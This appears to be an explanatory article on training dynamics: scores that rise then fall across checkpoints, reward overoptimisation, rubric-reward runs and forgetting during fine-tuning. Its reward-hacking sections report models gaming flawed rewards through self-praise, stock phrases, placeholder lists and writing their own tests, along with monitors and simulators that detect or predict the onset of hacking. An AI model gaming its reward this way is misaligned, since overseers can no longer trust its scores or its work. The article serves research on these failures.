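# Good behaviours that peak partway through training, and how to choose a checkpoint

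## Training runs, checkpoints and what counts as a peak

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that turns a piece of text into probabilities for what comes next. Training adjusts the weights slightly at each of thousands or millions of steps to raise some score. At intervals, the training software saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. By default, developers keep the final checkpoint, which comes from the last planned step. This makes sense if more training makes the model better, and more training usually does raise the score it optimises. But a model's honesty, robustness to unfamiliar inputs or calibration (how well its confidence matches how often it is right) may improve for part of a run and then get worse. An earlier checkpoint may then be better, provided the decline is real and somebody can identify the right checkpoint.

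### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Training the version with 32 billion weights took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

Pretraining and two shorter follow-up stages took about 47 of those days. The model processed 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, academic papers and code, learning to predict each token from the ones before it. The follow-up stages added higher-quality text and then long documents. At this point, a model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B an unfinished sentence about who was US president in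 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush, then went on to an internet gambling law and a description of the year 2009.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The Olmo team trained the model to imitate about 2.25 million example answers, going through the set twice. They then did preference tuning on 200,000 pairs of answers, one better and one worse. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method with the same aim, first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

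The last stage was mostly reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes answers, a program checks them (against a known solution in mathematics, or by running tests on code), and training makes the successful answers more likely. The team also included chat prompts, and another language model graded the responses to them.

They released a model after 750 steps of this, then continued the run for three more weeks and released step 2,300 as Olmo 3.1. Over the extra steps, the score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while the score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges chat answers, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. The team stopped the run because of computing limits and noted that performance had not yet levelled off.

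Developers save many copies of a model partly so that they can resume a long run after a crash. Saved copies also let researchers see when an ability appeared. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 42 Olmo 3 checkpoints from the three stages before SFT, and the first stage runs to step 1,413,814. Releasing one copy is practical because users want a single model to build on and developers have to pay for testing. Ettinger and colleagues spent 10 to 20% of their computing budget on evaluation while developing their smaller model, which has 7 billion weights.

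### Scores, distances and test sets

Training needs a score that a computer can produce millions of times. Developers can seldom measure what they want this way, so they use a substitute called the proxy score. A gold score is a more trusted measure of quality that training does not optimise, such as ratings from careful human judges.

Human judges are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, simulated them with a reward model of 6 billion weights, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised a language model against one of the small ones and tracked the score the large one gave its answers. That score rose and then fell. Training past the peak is overoptimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime in which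 a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward.

Steps are a poor measure of how far a model has travelled, since one step can change a model much more in one run than in another. Researchers often use KL divergence instead, which compares the new model's probabilities P with the starting model's probabilities Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over all possible outputs x, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time before training, and "yes" 90% of the time after. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If nothing had changed, it would be zero. Swapping P and Q gives 0.51, so the divergence is not strictly a distance, though people in the field call it one. It also doesn't measure whether a change is good or bad, and Gao and colleagues point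 out that a model can move a long way in directions that affect neither the proxy nor the gold score.

An in-distribution test draws its cases from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) test draws them from a different one. Lambert describes a card game that Chu and colleagues used, in which a model must combine four cards by arithmetic to reach 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, so new hands under that rule are in-distribution. The OOD test made those cards worth 11, 12 and 13, which a model could handle only if it had learned the arithmetic rather than memorised patterns.

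The selection set is the evaluation data developers use to choose a checkpoint. The reporting set is data they keep out of every choice and use once, to measure the checkpoint they chose. *AIPO* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, kept the two separate. During each 200-step run, the researchers scored the model every ten steps on questions they had set aside from the training data. They kept the checkpoint with the best score and took their published results from separate test sets. The Olmo team did something similar for long documents, using one test suite, RULER, during development and holding back another, HELMET. They were less strict in post-training, where many of their published scores come from the same suite they used to pick checkpoints.

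### Four shapes a curve can take

The Olmo 3 results show how differently behaviours can change in the same model. The last column of the table below gives the typical standard deviation when the team repeated a test on an unchanged model.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | RL, step 750 | RL, step 2,300 | Repeat-test spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 1.24 |
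| PopQA (recall of facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 0.16 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 | 0.88 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 | 0.25 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 | 1.48 |

AlpacaEval and PopQA scores rise and then decline, by far more than the spread between repeat tests. Stopping early helps in this case if one can stop near the peak, but different behaviours peak at different points. When Ettinger and colleagues varied the amount of preference data for a related model, chat and logic-puzzle scores stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on a mathematics competition had not yet levelled off, so no single stopping point was best for all three.

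The table compares the ends of successive training stages, and whether a peak is visible depends on where measurement begins. Someone who first measured AlpacaEval at the start of reinforcement learning would have seen only a decline.

Some behaviours decline from the first steps of a new stage. Chu and colleagues also trained models to navigate city streets using compass directions and tested them with "left" and "right". In Lambert's account, SFT reduced accuracy on that OOD test from 80.8% to 1.3%, even as performance on the trained version improved. Stopping early limits the damage, but every checkpoint is worse on the OOD test than the starting model, so developers have to decide how much loss to accept for the new skill. They might do better to switch to reinforcement learning, which raised accuracy on the same test from 80.8% to 91.8%.

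The IFEval score dips after preference tuning and then recovers. A developer who took the dip for the start of a decline and stopped training there would have missed a gain of 13 points. The dip is small. It is 3.3 points in one table and 1.4 in another table in the same paper, and a drop of 1.4 points would be hard to tell from noise. It is more believable because the IFBench score dips at the same stage, and both scores also dip in the 7-billion-weight model.

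MATH scores plateau. Stopping anywhere along the plateau gives almost the same score and saves computing time, so developers can choose a checkpoint on other grounds. GPQA scores probably plateau too, although the measured scores rise and then fall. The apparent fall from 58.1 to 56.7 is smaller than the spread between repeat tests, and the same Olmo 3.1 model scores 57.5 elsewhere in the paper.

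### Why a highest point is weak evidence of a peak

The GPQA row shows a general problem. Suppose a run has twenty checkpoints, as in *AIPO*, and all of them are equally good. Each measured score is the true value plus some independent noise, so every checkpoint has the same chance of scoring highest. The final checkpoint scores highest one time in twenty. The other nineteen times, the plot shows a high point followed by something lower, which is easy to misread as the model getting better and then worse. The highest score also overstates how good its checkpoint is, on average by nearly two standard deviations of the noise.

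Noise of this size is common. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion weights. This problem is worse because most papers on RLVR do not state how they chose their checkpoint, according to *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026).

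In *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, a competition entry, Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026) report a peak that their data don't establish. They trained networks on a visual navigation task and scored how well the networks' internal activity predicted recordings from the visual cortex of mice doing the same task. They concluded that results were best at around 200,000 training steps, but their highest score, 0.1517, came from a network trained for 1.14 million steps. Two networks trained for almost exactly 200,000 steps scored 0.1507 and 0.1470, a gap of about three quarters of the whole range among their nine deep networks. Because differences between networks with the same amount of training were nearly as large as any effect of training length, the data can't show where an optimum is, or whether there is one.

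To test whether an apparent peak is real, a researcher can first compare that checkpoint with the final one on questions that weren't used to find the peak. If the peak came from luck with the original questions, most of the advantage should disappear.

A real rise and fall in the model would normally also show in the neighbouring checkpoints, whereas a single high score between two ordinary ones is more likely to be noise. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) reports an average over ten consecutive checkpoints alongside the best single one. The ten-checkpoint window starts at the end of the run and slides backwards whenever its last score falls more than 2% below the average of the previous nine. A late collapse can therefore drop out of the average, so the whole curve is safer for studying late declines.

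Neither precaution helps if the run was a fluke. Two runs with the same settings but different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the data, can produce different models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that showing a 2-point gain from reinforcement learning is real takes about 100 seeds for each method compared, and a 5-point gain takes 16. It warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run as a substitute for the variation between runs.

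Those figures fit a standard rule of thumb that each side of a comparison needs about 16 × (s/d)² runs, where s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference to detect. They imply an s of about 5 points, which is large. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated its code-writing runs with three seeds and found standard deviations of 0.5 points or less for models with 32 billion weights and roughly 0.7 to 1 for models with 7 billion. If s is 1 point, four runs a side would be enough to detect a 2-point gain, though three seeds give only a rough estimate of s. Testing for a peak may take fewer runs still, because it compares two checkpoints from the same run, and the gap between them may vary less from seed to seed than the scores do, though checking this takes more than one run.

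When a decline survives these checks, there are three main possible causes. First, the proxy may stop tracking the goal. When the Olmo team ran reinforcement learning on instruction-following alone, the instruction score rose while the chat score fell, and mixing in other kinds of task prevented that fall. Second, new learning may overwrite old, as when the street-navigation model lost a skill it had before SFT. Third, competing solutions inside the network, such as a general rule and a store of memorised answers, may replace one another. A behaviour that depends on one of them then fades as the other takes over, and sometimes comes back later.

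## How true quality falls when a learned reward is optimised too far

When a reward model scores a language model's answers before reinforcement learning, the higher-scoring answers tend to be better, so training towards the score improves the language model at first. But training also changes which answers the language model gives, and the score may be a poor guide to the quality of the new ones.

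### How a rare bad answer takes over

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a model can give three answers to a prompt. Their true quality is 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. Before training, the model gives A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. The reward model scores A at 0.62, B at 0.48 and C at 0.64, because its score mixes true quality with an irrelevant feature that C has.

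This reward model would pass an ordinary test. In a sample of pairs of different answers from the untrained model, about 92% would be A against B, and the reward model ranks those correctly.

Reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence has a known ideal result. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(λr), where r is the answer's score and λ grows as the penalty weakens, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. For the three answers, that gives:

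| λ | A | B | C | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 10 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 30 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 100 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 200 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |

At first, probability moves mainly from B to A, which has both a higher reward and higher true quality. By λ = 30 almost no B is left, so the reward can rise further only if C replaces A. As the reward rises by its last 0.015, true quality falls by 0.307. With still more pressure the model would give C every time, and true quality would be much lower than at the start.

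### Which errors cause a fall

Many flawed rewards don't behave like this. If a score is always the true quality plus the same constant, it ranks answers correctly and can't cause a decline, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. Random noise isn't enough either. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy score equal to the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. When the proxy score is one point higher, the gold score is higher on average by

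Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise varies as much as the quality does, each extra point of reward brings, on average, half a point of quality. Quality rises more slowly than the reward, but it keeps rising.

Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse among the highest-scoring answers. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, it may learn that longer is better without limit, and the language model will then write answers longer than any in that data. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation stays useful if extreme quality is common relative to extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

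*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why the harm tends to come late. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then under the exp(λr) rule the top tenth of answers make up 15% of the model's output at λ = 1 (a KL divergence of 0.04 nats) and 63% at λ = 10 (1.3 nats). A reward model that misorders only its top tenth therefore does little damage early in training and a lot later. Zhang and colleagues also calculate that a reward model can misgrade most answers and still give nearly ideal results at moderate KL, provided it ranks the top tenth correctly.

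They tested this with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria that a language model checks. To refine the rubrics, they showed GPT-4.1 pairs of very good answers and asked what distinguished one answer from the other. Accuracy at ranking such pairs rose from 40% to 48%, with ties counted as errors. In long healthcare and finance runs, models trained on the original rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while those trained on the refined rubrics declined only late in the run.

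Sometimes true quality hardly rises before it falls, so the best checkpoint may be the starting model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while its reward rose. Some of that 14-question drop could be noise. But on a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong between the starting model and the final one, and only 4 went from wrong to right.

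### The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and measured the rise and fall in quality precisely enough to fit formulas to it. They optimised against the proxy using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the model's weights stay the same, but it writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. The KL divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing among 1,000 answers gives 5.9 nats.

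Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting model's gold score to zero. The fitted gold scores are:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α measures how much of the early optimisation turns into real improvement, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL at the peak.

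For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β. It reaches zero when ln d = α/β − 1, so the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its height there is β times that distance. The gain falls back to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is e times the distance at the peak, or about 7.4 times the KL.

If α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, for example, the gold score peaks at d = e², or about 7.4, which is a KL divergence of e⁴, or about 55 nats. The score there is 0.3 × 7.4, or about 2.2, in units of the gold score's standard deviation. At d = e³, or about 20, which is a KL divergence of e⁶, or about 403 nats, the model is back to the quality it started with.

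The top of this curve is broad. Any checkpoint between about 19 and 120 nats keeps at least 90% of the best gain, so a developer doesn't need to hit the peak exactly. Predicting where the peak lies is harder, because a small change in β moves it a long way. If β were 0.25 instead of 0.3, the peak would move from 55 nats to 181.

Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d, the square root of KL, grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If true quality peaks at step 200, the formula implies that the entire gain is gone by around step 540.

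The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start of training, where it implies an infinite slope. Larger reward models had a smaller β and so a later, higher peak, while a larger language model peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller one. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

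Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the pattern with open models and tested ways to prevent it. They flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human judges. They then trained five reward models and used as the reward either their lowest score or their average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Combined with a small KL penalty, both methods prevented the decline over 3,000 steps. Preventing it with a single reward model required a KL penalty 20 times as large, and the model being trained improved less.

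More preference data also helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons the reward model learns from and K is the KL divergence allowed from the starting model. Once K passes about ln M, moving further from the starting model gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as much data therefore extends the useful range by only 2.3 nats. The formula closely fits experiments with a gold model of 70 billion weights, but it describes methods that use KL efficiently. Reinforcement learning needs much more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so developers can't use ln M directly as a stopping point for a training run.

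### The same pattern with rubric rewards

Developers now often use rubrics to train models on tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. A language model judges each answer, and the reward is the weighted share of rubric criteria it marks as met.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on medical questions that each had about 30 grading criteria. GPT-4o mini supplied the rewards. Every 20 steps, the model answered 1,000 questions from HealthBench-Hard, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians. GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded these answers. Sonnet, which is stronger and costs 20 times as much, served as the gold judge.

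Both scores rose at first, but the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. A run on science questions deteriorated more. Its gold score on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly question answering, fell 21.5 points from its peak near step 200, to about 46% at step 600. Late in that run, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

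GPT-4o mini is a generous judge, but constant generosity can't explain why one score rises while the other falls. If it gave every set of answers 30 points too many, its curve would sit 30 points above the gold curve and rise and fall with it. A constant bias in Claude's grading would likewise shift the gold curve without changing its shape. The disagreement between the judges must therefore be changing as the model's answers change.

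Claude's errors could still be the ones that changed. If Claude marked long, heavily formatted answers too harshly, the gold score would fall as the model drifted towards that style, even if the content were no worse. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this. The placeholder lists make this unlikely to explain the whole science result, but the medical decline is only about 3 points and is easier to doubt.

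Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by changing the judge and keeping the other training settings the same. (The two papers share an author.) They measured how often each judge agreed with a panel of three stronger models on medical criteria. With GPT-4o mini, which agreed 83% of the time, the trained model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed 92% of the time, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint. The decline therefore seems to come from the judge's errors rather than from long training itself.

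When GPT-4o mini was the training judge, the share of criteria it marked as newly satisfied but the whole panel rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. However, a stronger judge doesn't correct flaws in the rubric itself. When strong models compared answers without the rubrics, they preferred the model from before training, even over the one trained with the stronger judge. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise.

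Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the decline by randomly leaving out some of each rubric's criteria at every step, a method they call rubric dropout. They reason that a stock phrase or layout that satisfies one generic criterion then no longer earns a reward every time. The table shows gold scores for the 8-billion-weight model, and the late averages cover steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
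|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mostly helps developers who train past the peak. Dropping half the criteria raised the average science score late in training by 7 points and the peak score by 2.3. On the medical questions, it raised the late average by about 2 points and the peak by 0.3. The medical gain is hard to distinguish from luck, since nearly all the settings had one run each. Two runs of a 4-billion-weight model on the medical questions, both with 50% dropout, had late averages of 23.1 and 26.2.

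### When reward hacking begins

Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task better. In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when it starts, because the flaws are unknown. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by adding known flaws to the scoring in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge grades each answer against a rubric, and a second adds a bonus if the answer contains a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, praise for itself or a fixed format.

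They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which two smoothed measures both pass their thresholds. One is the average gap between the reward with the bonus and the reward without it. The other is the share of high-scoring answers that contain the chosen feature. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs and took the most common result. In five of the six runs where hacking appeared, the results fell within 46 steps of each other. In the sixth, they ranged from step 301 to step 443 because the model adopted the rewarded format only gradually.

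Hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, and two further runs showed none. The timing seems to depend on whether the feature is already associated with good answers. The researchers compared the odds of the feature appearing in successful and unsuccessful answers over the first 60 steps of each run. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers, and hacking began at steps 460 and 478. For particular words and blessings the odds were nearly equal, and hacking began between steps 68 and 116. A feature that accompanies good answers gets reinforced along with them, which may be why the model finds it sooner. Six runs are too few to establish the pattern firmly.

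Reward hacking can leave a model worse than it began, or only reduce how much it gains from training. On HealthBench, the starting model scored 42.8, and training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4. Training with a bonus for particular words raised it only to 44.4, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent that looks for the onset of hacking in training records without seeing the bonus. It compares early and late answers, guesses what the shortcut might be, measures how common it is and narrows down the step where it took hold. The best version's estimate was off from the reference onset by an average of 20 steps, and most of the error came from the format run, where hacking emerged gradually. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs contained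 hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

An even more useful tool would predict the onset before training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) attempt this for programming tasks with a known loophole, such as letting the model write the tests that decide its reward. They define onset more simply, as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks. How often a model hacks before training doesn't determine its onset. Some models that hacked more at the start reached onset later, and repeated runs with identical settings had different onsets.

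SimHack simulates training by tracking, for each programming problem, the probabilities that the model solves it, hacks it or does something else. It doesn't simulate the network itself. At each simulated step, it draws some attempts at random, then updates the probabilities for every problem, because a rewarded hack on one can make hacks on others more likely. It estimates the size of these effects from a few real training runs.

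After being trained on ten runs of a 0.6-billion-weight model, the simulator predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-weight model under eight new training plans, with an error of 11.3%. Its ranking of the plans had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ranking. Estimates from five real runs of each plan were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because onsets vary so much that five runs give only a rough estimate of the median.

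The researchers then used SimHack to choose the order of the training problems. In real runs, the four chosen orders delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four simpler ones. The comparison somewhat favours SimHack, because one of the simpler orders put easy problems first, which brought hacking on early. SimHack needs real runs on the same set of problems and a reliable way to recognise hacks, so it can't reveal a loophole that nobody has noticed.

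### Collecting new feedback between rounds

A reward model becomes less accurate partly because the language model's answers move away from those the reward model was trained on. Developers can respond by collecting preferences on the new answers, training a new reward model and repeating the process. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that if k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, and α and β stay the same, the final gold score rises by βd ln k. In the earlier example, splitting the 55-nat run into four rounds would raise the gold score from 2.2 to about 5.3.

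Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on small models, with a larger reward model providing the gold score in place of human judges. After one round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and fell below that of the starting model. After four rounds, it stayed positive at high KL. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and none of the methods they tried eliminated overoptimisation.

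The best approach was to train each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far and restart the language model from its SFT checkpoint each time. The model that continued from the previous round's final checkpoint did worst. It overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Gao and colleagues' prediction assumes short rounds, but these lasted 6,000 steps each, long enough to go past the peak. A better reward model in the next round couldn't reliably reverse the overoptimisation, so Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for anyone who doesn't restart from the SFT checkpoint.

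## What fine-tuning on new data costs in generalisation and refusals

SFT can damage abilities that its examples don't cover, even when every example is correct. Researchers call this forgetting. It is different from overoptimisation, which requires a flawed reward. SFT uses no reward and only imitates example answers.

### Why the new task gives no warning

A model's abilities all depend on the same weights. Each step of SFT changes those weights to reduce the loss, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the answers in the new examples. The calculation includes nothing to preserve older abilities.

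Let g_new be the gradient of the new task's loss, which is the direction in weight space that raises this loss fastest. Let g_old be the same for an older ability. A step of size η against g_new changes the old loss by roughly

−η (g_old · g_new) + ½ η² (g_newᵀ H g_new)

where H describes how sharply the old loss curves. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the first term is negative and the older ability improves. If they oppose each other, it gets worse. If they are perpendicular, the first term vanishes, but the second can still do harm, especially when the steps are large.

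This allows for a rise and then a fall. Early in SFT, the model may learn things that both tasks need, such as a clear answer format, and later pick up details that help only with the new task. The balance also depends on the model. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the first term was mostly helpful in a Llama model, where fine-tuning could also improve OOD results. In two Qwen models, which were more prone to forgetting, the term was weaker and sometimes harmful.

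*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) defines catastrophic forgetting as a much higher loss on out-of-distribution data after fine-tuning than before. A test set drawn only from the new task can't detect this, though it can detect ordinary overfitting, in which the loss on unseen examples of that task starts to rise.

This damage can make a model fail even at the new task. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the example of a maths problem that must be answered in lowercase letters only. A model that has become better at maths but worse at following instructions gets the whole response wrong. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), most of the losses were on tests where the model has to write something, such as code or a maths solution, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. *Early Data Exposure Improves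 Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model forgot the least of the material it could already predict well after pretraining.

Image classifiers show a related pattern. Across many classifiers, out-of-distribution accuracy follows in-distribution accuracy along a nearly straight line, and a model above the line has "effective robustness". Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, found that models pretrained on large datasets were above the line during fine-tuning but back on it by the end. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes averaging the original and fine-tuned weights as one remedy.

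Effective robustness can peak while OOD accuracy is still rising. Suppose the line predicts 60% OOD accuracy for a model at one stage of training and 75% at a later stage. If the model's actual OOD accuracy rises from 66% to 75%, it gains nine points of accuracy but loses its six-point advantage over the line.

### The card game with changed rules

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OOD accuracy rises and then falls during SFT. The paper uses Chu and colleagues' card-arithmetic game, where face cards count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. Chu and colleagues had compared models at the end of SFT with models at the end of reinforcement learning, and concluded that SFT memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. Jin and colleagues tested the models throughout SFT and started reinforcement learning from many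 checkpoints.

In an unfinished earlier paper by Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, a Llama model with 11 billion weights broke the required answer format about 80% of the time at checkpoint 10 and solved none of the OOD hands. By checkpoint 50, it almost always used the right format and solved 12.4% of them. Its accuracy on these hands peaked at 17.5% at checkpoint 140, then fell to 9.0% by the end of SFT at checkpoint 1,100. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 15.4%. Under the training rules, accuracy kept rising throughout SFT, and the loss on unseen hands kept falling.

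Even the loss on the OOD hands would have been a poor guide. It began to rise at about checkpoint 50, while accuracy on the same hands improved until checkpoint 140. The researchers attribute this to the model becoming fixed on counting face cards as 10, so that it gave the correct OOD answers very low probability, while its arithmetic was still improving. Their error counts don't clearly support this. The share of steps with wrong numbers in the formula fell after checkpoint 30 and stayed below 8% from checkpoint 50 to checkpoint 150.

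The OOD test had only 234 hands. The model got 41 right at its peak, 21 after SFT and 36 after reinforcement learning. The fall of 20 hands is probably real. In a separate SFT run, the number correct fell from 38 at checkpoint 100 to 11 at checkpoint 1,200, so chance is an even less likely explanation there. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the earlier paper reports a fall from 46 hands to 40, which could easily be noise.

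Jin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning restores lost ability but rarely beats the best SFT checkpoint. But they chose that checkpoint by its OOD score, which biases the score upward. The ten checkpoints from 60 to 150 average 15.6%, about two points below the best of them and almost the same as the score after reinforcement learning. A fairer reading is that reinforcement learning returned the Llama model to the level of a typical early checkpoint.

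### Where reinforcement learning can restore the loss

In the Llama model, reinforcement learning raised OOD accuracy only when it began from SFT checkpoints between 420 and 1,200. The researchers attribute this to the mix of rewards. Reinforcement learning compares better answers with worse ones, so the model learns little if nearly all its answers are wrong or nearly all are right. At these checkpoints, the model solved about 40% to 80% of hands under the training rules.

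A second experiment, with Qwen-2.5-7B and a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, supports the range but not the explanation. Jin and colleagues started reinforcement learning from 16 SFT checkpoints. OOD accuracy rose from all eight checkpoints between 400 and 1,100, and fell from all eight outside that range. Each change is small and noisy, but such a clean split is unlikely to be luck. However, the model was solving 61% to 68% of hands under the training rules at checkpoints 1,200 to 1,600. That should have given a good mix of rewards, so something else must have made those late checkpoints hard to repair.

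To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers split each weight matrix W into three parts:

W = UΣVᵀ

Multiplying by Vᵀ rotates the input, Σ stretches it along fixed axes by amounts called singular values, and U rotates the result. The columns of U and V are the singular vectors. When the researchers took a model from the end of SFT and restored the singular values from its OOD peak, almost nothing changed. Restoring the singular vectors had much larger effects. In the Llama model, restoring them in the first ten and last five layers recovered OOD accuracy, while the Qwen model's OOD accuracy changed little.

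This result is only weak evidence about what caused the forgetting. The singular values hardly moved during training, so nearly all of the change in the weights was in the vectors. Restoring the old vectors is therefore almost the same as restoring the old weights, which would undo the forgetting whatever its cause. The result is more useful for showing which layers matter. The researchers also found that SFT and reinforcement learning rotated the vectors by similar amounts, so the amount of rotation can't explain why SFT harmed OOD accuracy and reinforcement learning repaired it.

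To test a remedy based on this idea, they removed the part of each SFT update that would change the matrix's strongest singular directions. At checkpoint 800, OOD accuracy was 11.5% with this protection and 6.0% without it, and accuracy under the training rules was also slightly higher with it. By checkpoint 1,200, OOD accuracy was 7.7% with the protection and 4.7% without it, so the protection slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

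### The same test on general abilities

Card games are a narrow test, so Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on reasoning examples from Open-R1, a public reproduction of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on maths problems. The OOD tests covered other abilities and included TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model avoids common misconceptions.

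| Test | OOD peak | End of SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 66.96 | 59.50 | 65.20 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 61.37 | 52.13 | 52.31 |
| Safety | 74.50 | 70.10 | 72.90 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.93 | 32.80 | 33.92 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 67.14 | 65.71 | 71.43 |
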